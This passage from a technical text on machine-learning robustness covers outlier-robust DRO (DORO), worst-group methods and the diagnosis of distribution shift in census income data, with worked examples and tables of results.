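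| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.8 | 41.1 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| | Group DRO | 94.7 | 41.1 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

Under standard settings, Group DRO did not help the worst group in CelebA, because the network fitted almost every training image. Once all groups have a training loss near zero, changing their weights has little effect. The penalty stopped the network from fitting everything, so Group DRO's weights could influence which errors remained. Without Group DRO, the penalty reduced performance on the worst group.

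Developers usually define groups by the recorded label, so mislabeled examples from a large group can account for much of a small one, as with small CIFAR classes. If annotators mislabeled 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land, the errors would make up 38% of the images recorded as waterbirds on land, and Group DRO would emphasize them along with the real waterbirds.

### Training on the highest losses

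Many datasets have no group labels. A developer can then train on the examples with the highest losses, whichever group they belong to. The average loss over the worst share α of the data is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell-c,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

The best threshold c is the loss that a share α of the examples exceeds. If a group makes up at least a share α of the data, its average loss can't be higher than the average over the worst share α. Lowering CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every such group, without the developer having to know which examples belong to which group. A related method, χ²-DRO, weights each example above a threshold in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the threshold, so extreme losses count even more.

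Suppose seven of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, the other three have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, and the example with a loss of 5.0 is mislabeled. With α = 0.2, CVaR averages the two largest losses and gives 3.1, mostly because of the mislabeled example. That example has a tenth of the weight in ordinary training but half the weight under CVaR.

Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR and χ²-DRO did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. The researchers then trained a model normally, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining examples, both DRO methods did well and were stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels badly hurt both methods again but barely affected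 ordinary training. The flipping is stronger evidence than the removal that outliers cause the problem, because the removed examples probably included correctly labeled people whose outcomes were hard to predict, and many methods look steadier on easy data.

### Setting the very highest losses aside

DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization, assumes that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution:

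$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\tilde P$$

Its risk function considers every way of taking a share ε out of the data and uses the one that leaves the lowest DRO risk:

$$R_{\varepsilon}(\theta)=\inf_{P'}\left\{R_{\text{DRO}}(\theta;P'):\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\text{ for some }\tilde P'\right\}$$

The solution is to remove the highest losses. In the example with ten losses, removing the 5.0 gives the mislabeled example no weight and leaves 1.2 and 1.0 as the worst two, with an average of 1.1. (The formula gives 1.11, because 20% of nine examples is 1.8 examples.)

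For each training batch, DORO sorts the losses, drops the highest fraction ε of them, computes CVaR or the χ² risk on the rest, and takes a step to lower that risk. The best CelebA settings for CVaR were a batch size of 400 images, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, so DORO dropped the two images with the highest losses and trained on roughly the next 80. Dropped images stay in the dataset and can be used in later batches if their losses are no longer among the highest.

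Zhai and colleagues prove that if the average squared loss on clean data is bounded, the model with the lowest DORO risk has a CVaR on clean data close to the best possible. The gap grows with √ε, so four times as many outliers at most roughly double it. They also bound the loss of the worst group. With CVaR, the bound is the larger of two numbers:

$$R_{\max}\le\max\left\{3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\;\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

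Here α is the share of the smallest group, and σ² bounds the average squared loss for every setting of the model's parameters. For blond men in CelebA, α is 0.0085, and with ε = 0.005 the second number is about 25σ. A model that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every image, so σ is at least 0.69 and the second number is at least 17. Under this guarantee, the model could still do far worse than guessing on blond men.

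### Results on CelebA and CivilComments

The case for DORO thus rests mainly on experiments. Besides COMPAS and CelebA, Zhai and colleagues used CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments labeled as toxic or not. Its 16 groups combine the label with the people a comment mentions, such as Muslims or women. CelebA also had 16 overlapping groups, of which blond men were the smallest. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy:

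| Training | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

DORO's gain is clearest for CVaR on CelebA. The table shows CVaR at its own best setting, α = 0.1. At α = 0.2, where DORO did best, CVaR alone reached only 49.9% accuracy on the worst group, so dropping two images per batch added 22 points. DORO also made CVaR steadier. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy between epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0.

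In the χ² results on CelebA, average accuracy fell slightly with DORO and the gain for the worst group was well within the margin of error, so these results don't support the claim that DORO consistently improves both measures. On CivilComments, the margins of error for CVaR with and without DORO also overlap.

The theory requires ε to be at least the true share of outliers, which developers rarely know. Zhai and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. On CelebA with α = 0.2, accuracy rose until ε reached 0.005 and then fell. From this curve they guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, but they did not check the labels. The best ε was 0.01 on CivilComments and 0.2 on COMPAS. The best α on CelebA was also far larger than the share of blond men, so in practice neither parameter followed directly from the group sizes.

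### Whether trimming removes the smallest group

Rare groups, like outliers, tend to have high losses, so DORO could drop the people it is meant to protect. Dropping 1% of CelebA's training set would remove 1,628 images, which is more than the number of blond men in it. Dropping 0.5% would remove 814 images, equal to 59% of the number of blond men. DORO could also keep dropping the same image, because a dropped image contributes nothing to training and its loss stays high unless the model learns about it from similar images.

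Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can always tell a small group from outliers using the training data alone. To illustrate the idea behind their proof, suppose that model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the examples and zero on the rest, model B has a loss of 0.5 on every example, and α is 0.1. If the 1% is a real group, A has a CVaR of 1.0 and B is the better model. If the 1% consists of errors, A has a CVaR of zero on the clean data and is better. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the data to choose between the models must be wrong in one case.

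This worst case may not occur in a given dataset. Zhai and colleagues don't report which CelebA images DORO dropped, but its worst-group accuracy averaged 72.2%, so the model must have learned to recognize most blond men. It could have learned this partly from images of blond women. The fall in worst-group accuracy above 0.5% would be expected if DORO had begun to drop useful rare images, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

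Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) ran a more direct test in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, because they simulated the data and knew which examples were outliers. Survival models predict the time until an event such as death. Researchers usually measure their accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of people that the model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance.

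Kim and colleagues' method also trims the data and then emphasizes the worst of the remaining examples. It does this with two sets of weights. With n equally weighted examples, an example's first weight q′ can be at most 1/(n(1 − ε)), and its final weight q can be at most q′/α. Kim and colleagues choose q′ to lower the loss and q to raise it. For ordinary losses, the result is the same as CVaR with DORO. The Cox loss, which is common for survival models, compares each person who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. Changing one person's weight therefore changes the loss for others, so sorting the examples by loss no longer gives the right weights. Kim and colleagues instead adjust both sets of weights in small steps, using the gradient of the whole loss.

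In one simulation, 90% of the training examples came from a majority group, 8% from a minority in which some risk factors had the opposite effect, and 2% from an outlier distribution. The table shows the average C-index over ten runs:

| Share trimmed | Overall, 500 examples | Worst group, 500 examples | Overall, 1,000 examples | Worst group, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.599 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.441 |
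| 1% | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| 2% | 0.737 | 0.522 | 0.746 | 0.455 |
| 5% | 0.764 | 0.458 | 0.774 | 0.460 |

Overall performance kept improving as the method trimmed more. Performance on the worst group peaked at 1% or 2% trimming, then fell to about that of an ordinary Cox model, which scored 0.456 and 0.449. This is what we would expect if the objection were right, because trimming 5% removes some valid examples along with all the outliers. But the differences are about one standard deviation, and even the best values are barely above chance.

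The result was different in an easier simulation with 3,000 examples, only two features and the same group shares. Trimming 5% raised the worst group's C-index to about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary Cox model. Trimming more than the true share of outliers did no obvious harm there, possibly because the minority had more examples and a simpler pattern to learn.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

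DORO doesn't use group labels in training, but Zhai and colleagues used them on the validation set to decide which epoch's model to keep. When they kept the model with the highest average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as the 45.8% for ordinary training. Keeping the model with the lowest CVaR on the validation set gave 39.8%. They regard choosing a model without group labels as an open problem, and cite a theorem by Hu and colleagues which implies that, without information about the groups, no selection rule is provably better than average accuracy.

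Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, by the average of the highest 5% or 10% of validation losses. They tested the method on METABRIC, which has records of 1,793 breast cancer patients, and on FLC, a study of 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county. To make outliers, they took the 2% of training examples with the highest predicted risk and drew new survival times as if the risk were reversed. The table gives the worst-group C-index for linear models, with settings chosen by the highest 10% of losses for the two DRO methods:

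| Training | METABRIC, no added outliers | METABRIC, 2% outliers | FLC, no added outliers | FLC, 2% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox model | 0.575 | 0.501 | 0.629 | 0.618 |
| χ²-DRO | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.629 | 0.626 |
| Trimming and reweighting | 0.607 | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.631 |

On METABRIC, the new method was already ahead without added outliers, so resistance to outliers explains only part of its lead. Adding outliers also did little harm to χ²-DRO, unlike on COMPAS. On FLC, the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations. With neural networks and 2% outliers, the new method did slightly worse than the best alternative on both datasets.

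The selection rule also depended on a clean validation set, which Kim and colleagues had because they added outliers only to the training data. If the validation set had the same errors, its highest losses would include them, and a developer could choose the model that fits the errors best. The developer also needs a sensible range of values to try for ε. The options were 0, 5% and 10%, and the largest could have removed the smallest METABRIC group entirely, since that group has only 7.5% of the patients.

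### A guarantee for linear models

DORO's guarantees apply to the model with the lowest DORO risk, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that finding this model is generally difficult for neural networks. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas criticize DORO in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) because its algorithm comes with no bound on its error or running time. They also avoid CVaR, which they consider too sensitive to extreme examples.

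Their alternative covers linear models with convex losses that change at a limited rate, such as logistic regression. An adversary may inspect the training data and replace a share ε of it with anything. At test time, the inputs may shift by an average distance of up to ρ, which defines a Wasserstein set of distributions. For these models, the worst case over all such shifts has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w;x,y)\right]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

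Here w is the model's parameter vector and ζ is the highest rate at which the loss can change with the prediction. With ρ = 0.1, ζ = 1 and a norm of 3, the shift adds 0.3 to the loss. This form replaces the search for the worst distribution with ordinary training plus a penalty on large parameters.

The remaining task is to use contaminated examples to estimate the loss on clean data. At each step, the algorithm needs a weighted average of the training inputs, and a few extreme inputs could move an ordinary average arbitrarily far. Li and colleagues instead use a robust estimate of the average, which limits the influence of extreme inputs without sorting examples by loss. They prove that the algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a model whose worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

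This solves a different problem from the one in CelebA. The set of distributions contains those produced by moving the inputs a limited amount, so it does not raise the share of a particular small group. The adversary could also replace every member of a group that makes up less than ε of the data, and then no algorithm could learn about that group from the remaining data.

### Inferring groups from a first model's errors

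*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a model's mistakes to find the small groups. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, but stops training early or regularizes the model to keep it from memorizing the exceptions. It then trains a second model, giving extra weight to the training examples the first one misclassified. On Waterbirds, a first model that relies on the background will misclassify many birds in the two small groups.

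The first model will also disagree with most wrong labels, so training the second model gives those examples extra weight too. Like CVaR, the method works only if most of the surprising examples are rare and correctly labeled.

Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to separate rare groups from outliers by clustering examples according to their gradients, meaning the changes in the model's parameters that would lower their loss. Two examples with the same loss can have very different gradients. Members of a rare group should form a cluster, while outliers should fall outside any cluster. However, systematic errors could also form a cluster, for example when annotators label many similar landbirds as waterbirds.

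### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a developer may not need to change the main training run. The last layer of a network combines the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network learns features of both the birds and the backgrounds, but its last layer gives the backgrounds too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The background doesn't predict the class in that set, so the new layer relies more on the bird.

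The table compares average and worst-group accuracy. The first four rows come from *Just Train Twice* and the last from Kirichenko and colleagues:

| Training | Waterbirds: average / worst | CelebA: average / worst | CivilComments: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.6 / 57.4 |
| CVaR | 96.0 / 75.9 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
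| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 88.9 / 69.9 |
| New last layer | 94.2 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 87.2 / 70.1 |

All five methods used group labels on a validation set. Only Group DRO also needed group labels for the whole training set, but training a new last layer worked about as well without them. DORO's 72.2% on CelebA is lower than the last three methods' results, but the experiments used different networks and settings. On CivilComments, ordinary training reached 64.6% in the DORO experiments and 57.4% here, a larger difference than DORO's gain over CVaR.

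Last-layer retraining also makes wrong labels easier to deal with. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so a balanced set of four groups has at most 728 images. People can check that many labels by hand, and they can recognize a blond man as a rare but correct example, whereas a high loss does not distinguish such an example from a mislabeled one. Checking the small set does not fix the earlier layers, which were trained on the uncorrected data. If those layers have no features that distinguish the rare group's classes, a new last layer cannot distinguish them either.

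## Diagnosing shift in income prediction across US states

A waterbird looks like a waterbird in front of any background, so a developer working with Waterbirds mainly has to change how much each group counts in training. Predictions about people are often less stable. Two people with the same age, schooling and job can have very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico.

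*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied such differences with ACS Income, a dataset drawn from a US Census Bureau survey. The task is to use nine variables, including age, education, occupation and working hours, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The records cover people aged 16 or over who work at least an hour a week and earn at least $100 a year (*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning*, 2025). There are about 1.6 million records from the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

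Liu and colleagues also used four other datasets, on moving house, public health insurance, the length of taxi rides and the severity of traffic accidents. They compared 22 training methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer has labeled records from one state, with distribution P, and wants a low average loss in another state, with distribution Q. If the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both, so that Q(y | x) = P(y | x), she can rewrite the loss she cares about as a loss on the data she has:

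$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\sum_x Q(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ell=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell]$$

The weight w(x) is Q(x)/P(x), the same ratio that gave the cartoons a weight of 20. As before, every input that occurs in deployment must also occur in training.

If 80% of people in the training set live in cities and 20% in the countryside, but the deployment state is split evenly, each urban record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each rural record gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Among 1,000 training records, the 800 urban ones then have a total weight of 500, as do the 200 rural ones.

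Half of the weighted average now rests on only 200 people, which makes it less certain. The effective sample size measures this cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times0.625^2+200\times2.5^2}=640$$

If losses have the same variance in both groups, the weighted average from 1,000 records is about as uncertain as a plain average from 640 records of the deployment state. If only 2% of the training records were rural, this effective sample size would fall to 78.

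Counting shares works for town and country but not for the full set of census variables, because few people share the same values on all of them. According to *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), the ten variables become about 284 columns when each category is coded separately. Developers can instead train a classifier to tell the two states' records apart. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of records from each state and gives a record a probability π of coming from the deployment state, the record's weight is π/(1 − π). For a rural record in the example, π is 0.5/0.7, or 0.714, so the weight is again 2.5.

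These weights depend only on the inputs, so unlike CVaR, they don't give a mislabeled record extra weight for having a high loss. But they don't detect wrong labels either, and a labeling error in a rural record counts four times as much as one in an urban record.

### Why input weights cannot repair a changed relation

Suppose that 70 of 100 Californian managers with the same recorded variables earn over $50,000, but only 30 of 100 such managers in Puerto Rico do. Giving the Californian managers a weight of ten turns the counts into 700 and 300, and the share of high earners is still 70%. The same holds for any weight. With cross-entropy, the weighted loss at input x for a predicted probability p is

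$$w(x)\left[-P(1\mid x)\log p-P(0\mid x)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and p = P(1 | x) minimizes it whatever w(x) is. A model flexible enough to fit the data will predict a high income for all these managers, and will be wrong about 70% of them in Puerto Rico. Weights do affect a simpler model that can't fit everyone, since they determine whom it fits best, but the labels it fits are still Californian.

A weight that also depends on the label could solve the problem. Weighting high earners by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and the others by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 would change their weighted counts from 70 and 30 to 30 and 70. But to calculate these weights, the developer must know what share of such managers in Puerto Rico earn over $50,000, which is what she wanted the model to predict.

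### Splitting a drop in accuracy

She therefore needs to know how much of a drop in accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and income. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for separating the two. It requires enough labeled deployment data to measure accuracy, but not necessarily enough to train a new model.

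To compare the relation only on inputs that occur in both states, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which is high where both states have many people and low where either has few:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on people with inputs x in the training state, and R_Q(x) the same in the deployment state. The total change in loss is then

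$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{changed inputs}}$$

The first term is large if the deployment state has more of the people whose incomes the model already predicted poorly in training. The second term compares the model's performance in the two states on the same mix of people. The third term is large if the deployment state has many people of kinds that were rare or absent in training and the model does badly on them.

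In the example with town and country, suppose the model is wrong about 15% of urban and 25% of rural people in the training state, and about 20% and 35% in the deployment state:

| Mix of people | Labels from | Urban share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training state | Training state | 80% | 17.0% |
| Shared | Training state | 68% | 18.2% |
| Shared | Deployment state | 68% | 24.8% |
| Deployment state | Deployment state | 50% | 27.5% |

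The error rises by 10.5 points. Of these, 6.6 come from a change in the relation between the inputs and income, and 3.9 come from a change in the inputs themselves, which is the only part that reweighting could address.

The classifier that distinguishes the states also supplies the weights for this calculation. With equal numbers of records from each state, a training record gets a weight proportional to π and a deployment record gets one proportional to 1 − π. Neither π nor 1 − π can exceed one, so a few unusual records can't dominate the result as they can with π/(1 − π). Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to how they defined the shared distribution.

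The diagnosis depends on which variables the dataset contains. If people in one state are better educated, the difference counts as a change in inputs when the dataset records education, and as a changed relation between inputs and income when it doesn't.

### How often the relation had changed

Liu and colleagues applied this method to pairs of places or years, using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows seven pairs they chose to cover a range of shifts. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in deployment accuracy across all methods and settings that a linear function of training accuracy explains.

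| Task | Training → deployment | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
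| Health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers made the last pair by changing the mix of ages within California, because nearly all the natural shifts they found involved a changed relation. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) The result may not hold for pairs with smaller drops.

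Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, but nine census variables leave out much of what determines an income. Because the R² values are low, a developer also can't rely on the model that does best on the training distribution to do best on another when the relation changes.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a more favorable result on a different set of tasks, where accuracy before and after the shift tended to rise together. It also found that accuracy tended to drop more where class frequencies changed more. The split above does not show those changes separately.

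### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on 20,000 Californian records and tested it on 4,000 from Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.8%. To find where the relation between features and income differed most, they trained one model on each place's records, weighted towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to the gap between the two models' predictions. The tree showed a large gap for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

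This suggested where to collect labels. Adding labeled data from 250 Puerto Ricans in the region the tree had found raised accuracy more than adding data from 250 chosen at random.

It also suggested that the model was missing a variable, English proficiency. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census data, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, compared with 81.5% in California. It made no significant difference when they deployed the model in South Dakota.

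They infer that the relation is roughly the same in both places once English is included, but their figures give reason to doubt this. Only 10.6% of the Puerto Ricans in the dataset earn over $50,000, compared with 41.1% of the Californians. If the test records have the same proportions, a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be right 89.4% of the time. A model that had learned a relation valid in both places should do at least as well as that rule, so some of the change probably remains.

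### Estimating label shift without new labels

Knowing that high incomes are much rarer in Puerto Rico would help. Under label shift, a developer can estimate the new class frequencies from unlabeled deployment data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates them using the confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted class ŷ occurs with each true class y.

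If P(x | y) stays fixed, the classifier makes the same mistakes on members of each class in both places. The frequency of each prediction in deployment is therefore

$$Q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j P(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{Q(y=j)}{P(y=j)}$$

In matrix form this is μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. The developer measures the confusion matrix C on held-out labeled data from the training state, and the prediction frequencies μ on unlabeled deployment data.

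Suppose 40% of people in the training state are high earners, and the classifier recognizes 75% of them but also classes 15% of low earners as high:

| Prediction | High earner | Low earner |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.51 |

In the deployment state, the model predicts a high income for 21% of people. Solving 0.30w₁ + 0.09w₂ = 0.21 and 0.10w₁ + 0.51w₂ = 0.79 gives w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 1.5. The true share of high earners is therefore 0.25 × 40%, or 10%, less than half the predicted share. The developer can retrain with these class weights or use them to adjust the predicted probabilities. For example, a manager with a 70% chance of a high income in the training state has a 28% chance in the deployment state. Label shift changes the relation between input and label in a regular way that class weights can correct.

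The classifier need not be accurate, but C must have an inverse. If the classifier predicted a high income equally often for both classes, we could not estimate the class frequencies from its predictions. If the two rates differ only slightly, small sampling errors in μ become large errors in w. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes one variant that limits these errors by keeping the weights close to one, and another that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from the predicted probabilities.

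A more serious risk is that P(x | y) has changed too. Suppose 10% of people in the deployment state are high earners, and the classifier wrongly labels 25% of low earners there as high, instead of 15%. It will then predict a high income for 30% of people, and the formula will put the share of high earners at 25%. With two classes, the predictions alone are not enough to detect the mistake.

Label shift alone doesn't seem to explain why the model's accuracy falls from 81.4% in California to 71.8% in Puerto Rico. Given the share of high earners in each place, it could do so only if the model missed almost no high earners and classed about 32% of low earners as high earners. Errors that one-sided are unlikely from a model trained for accuracy in California, where most people are low earners.

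### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| More people of kinds that the model finds hard but has seen in training | Importance weighting | Unlabeled deployment records |
| People of kinds rare or absent in training | New labels for those people | Labels from a targeted survey |
| Relation changed because of a missing variable | Add the variable and retrain | The variable for people in both places |
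| Relation changed for unknown or unmeasurable reasons | New labels and a new model | Many labeled deployment records |
| Only the class frequencies changed | Class weights from the confusion matrix | Unlabeled deployment records |

Cai and colleagues tested three of these remedies on census data, predicting whether a person has a job. They built each shift themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis. A model trained on West Virginia data without education as a feature was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the features and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

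They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the model's failure on the general population to people unlike those in the training data, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, reweighting was enough and raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The two experiments used different training sets, so these results don't show that reweighting is better than collecting data.

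Making training and deployment inputs look alike can backfire if the relation between features and labels then changes. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network features that do not reveal whether an example comes from training or deployment. On satellite photographs, Cai and colleagues found that it reduced the loss due to changed features but increased the loss due to a change in that relation, and it did no better overall than ordinary training.

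Wrong labels can also look like a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as with the cats that annotators labeled as dogs. If one state's survey records incomes less accurately, collecting more labels from it would teach the model the survey's errors. Before choosing a remedy, a developer should have someone check a sample of the deployment labels that differ from the model's predictions.

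### Whether robust training helps

Some methods try to prepare a model for shift without first diagnosing it. Liu and colleagues tested several forms of DRO, including DORO, along with Just Train Twice and other methods for imbalance and fairness. DRO's results varied greatly between settings, and the imbalance and fairness methods did about as well as the plain XGBoost they were built on. Choosing settings with a small labeled sample from the deployment state helped DRO and the tree-based methods considerably.

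*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025), the later version of this work by Wang, Liu and colleagues, extends the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Changed relations were again the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the set of distributions that DRO guarded against. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) examined many tabular datasets and found no usable gain from methods that look for causal relations in the hope that these stay the same everywhere.

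Newer tests on the census data can detect some shifts without deployment labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) measures how much each variable contributes to a model's predictions, and trains a classifier to tell two places apart by these contributions. For income models, the classifier's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for inland US states and higher for Puerto Rico. The method gives a useful warning, but it would miss a halving of everyone's income if nothing else changed, because the contributions would stay the same.

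*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) estimates the average outcome in a target state, in this case the share of people earning over $50,000, and allows for more than one kind of shift. It improved most on existing methods in states where existing methods had large errors, such as Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. Its confidence intervals were also more reliable than those of plain weighting methods, but they still missed the true value too often for California, New York and Tennessee.

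### The comparison by Wiles and colleagues

Wiles and colleagues ran a similarly large comparison on images, with 19 methods, six datasets and more than 85,000 models. They assumed that images with given attributes look the same in training and testing, and that only the frequencies of the attributes change. This assumption excludes much of the shift between California and Puerto Rico, but it let them control each shift precisely. The test data contained every combination of the chosen attributes equally often.

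| Condition in training | What worked best on average |
|---|---|
| Two attributes occur together, as bird and background do in Waterbirds | Generating new images with a different attribute |
| Some attribute values are rare | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Some attribute values are absent | Pretraining and standard image augmentation |

No method was best in every case. Pretraining worked well on artificial images but often failed to help on tissue scans and wildlife photographs. Randomly changing colors was essential on two of the artificial datasets but harmful on the tissue scans, where color carries information. Methods designed specifically for distribution shift, including Just Train Twice, helped only a little, if at all.

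Adding label noise left the methods' relative performance fairly stable, but shrinking the dataset changed it. With few examples, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, but pretraining and generated images still helped. The choice of label also mattered, since every method performed perfectly on unseen attribute values when the task was to recognize the color of simple shapes instead of their shape.

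Wiles and colleagues conclude that one cannot choose the best method from the dataset alone, and recommend methods that can use knowledge of the shift when it is available. They are more optimistic about general-purpose remedies than Liu and colleagues, partly because images allow remedies that tables do not. Flipping a photograph of a deer does not change its label, but no comparable change to a census record is sure to leave the person's income the same. Pretraining is now available for tables too, and *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses ACS Income to test how pretrained models transfer between states. Pretraining could help models learn better general patterns, but it cannot add variables missing from the records, such as proficiency in English.

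## Web image-caption data and the robustness of CLIP

Wiles and colleagues pretrained their models on ImageNet, which consists mostly of ordinary photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used a much broader set of 400 million web images, each paired with its accompanying text. Their model, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), lost far less accuracy than earlier models on changed versions of ImageNet. CLIP differed from those models in several ways, so it took further experiments to find out which one made it more robust.

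### How CLIP learns from captions

To cover many subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for images whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term, which limited the share of the most common subjects. Some of the text describes the image, but some is a comment or title that barely mentions what the image shows.

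Predicting such text word for word is hard, so CLIP learns an easier task: matching N images to their N captions. One network turns image i into a vector u_i and another turns caption j into a vector v_j, both of length one. The product u_i · v_j measures how well the two match. The loss averages two cross-entropies, one for finding the right caption for each image and one for finding the right image for each caption:

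$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

Training also adjusts the scale s, up to a limit of 100. If a photograph of an otter scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a caption about a bicycle, then at s = 100 the right caption gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of the wrong one. Each batch holds 32,768 pairs, and even a vague caption is useful if it fits its image better than most other captions in the batch do.

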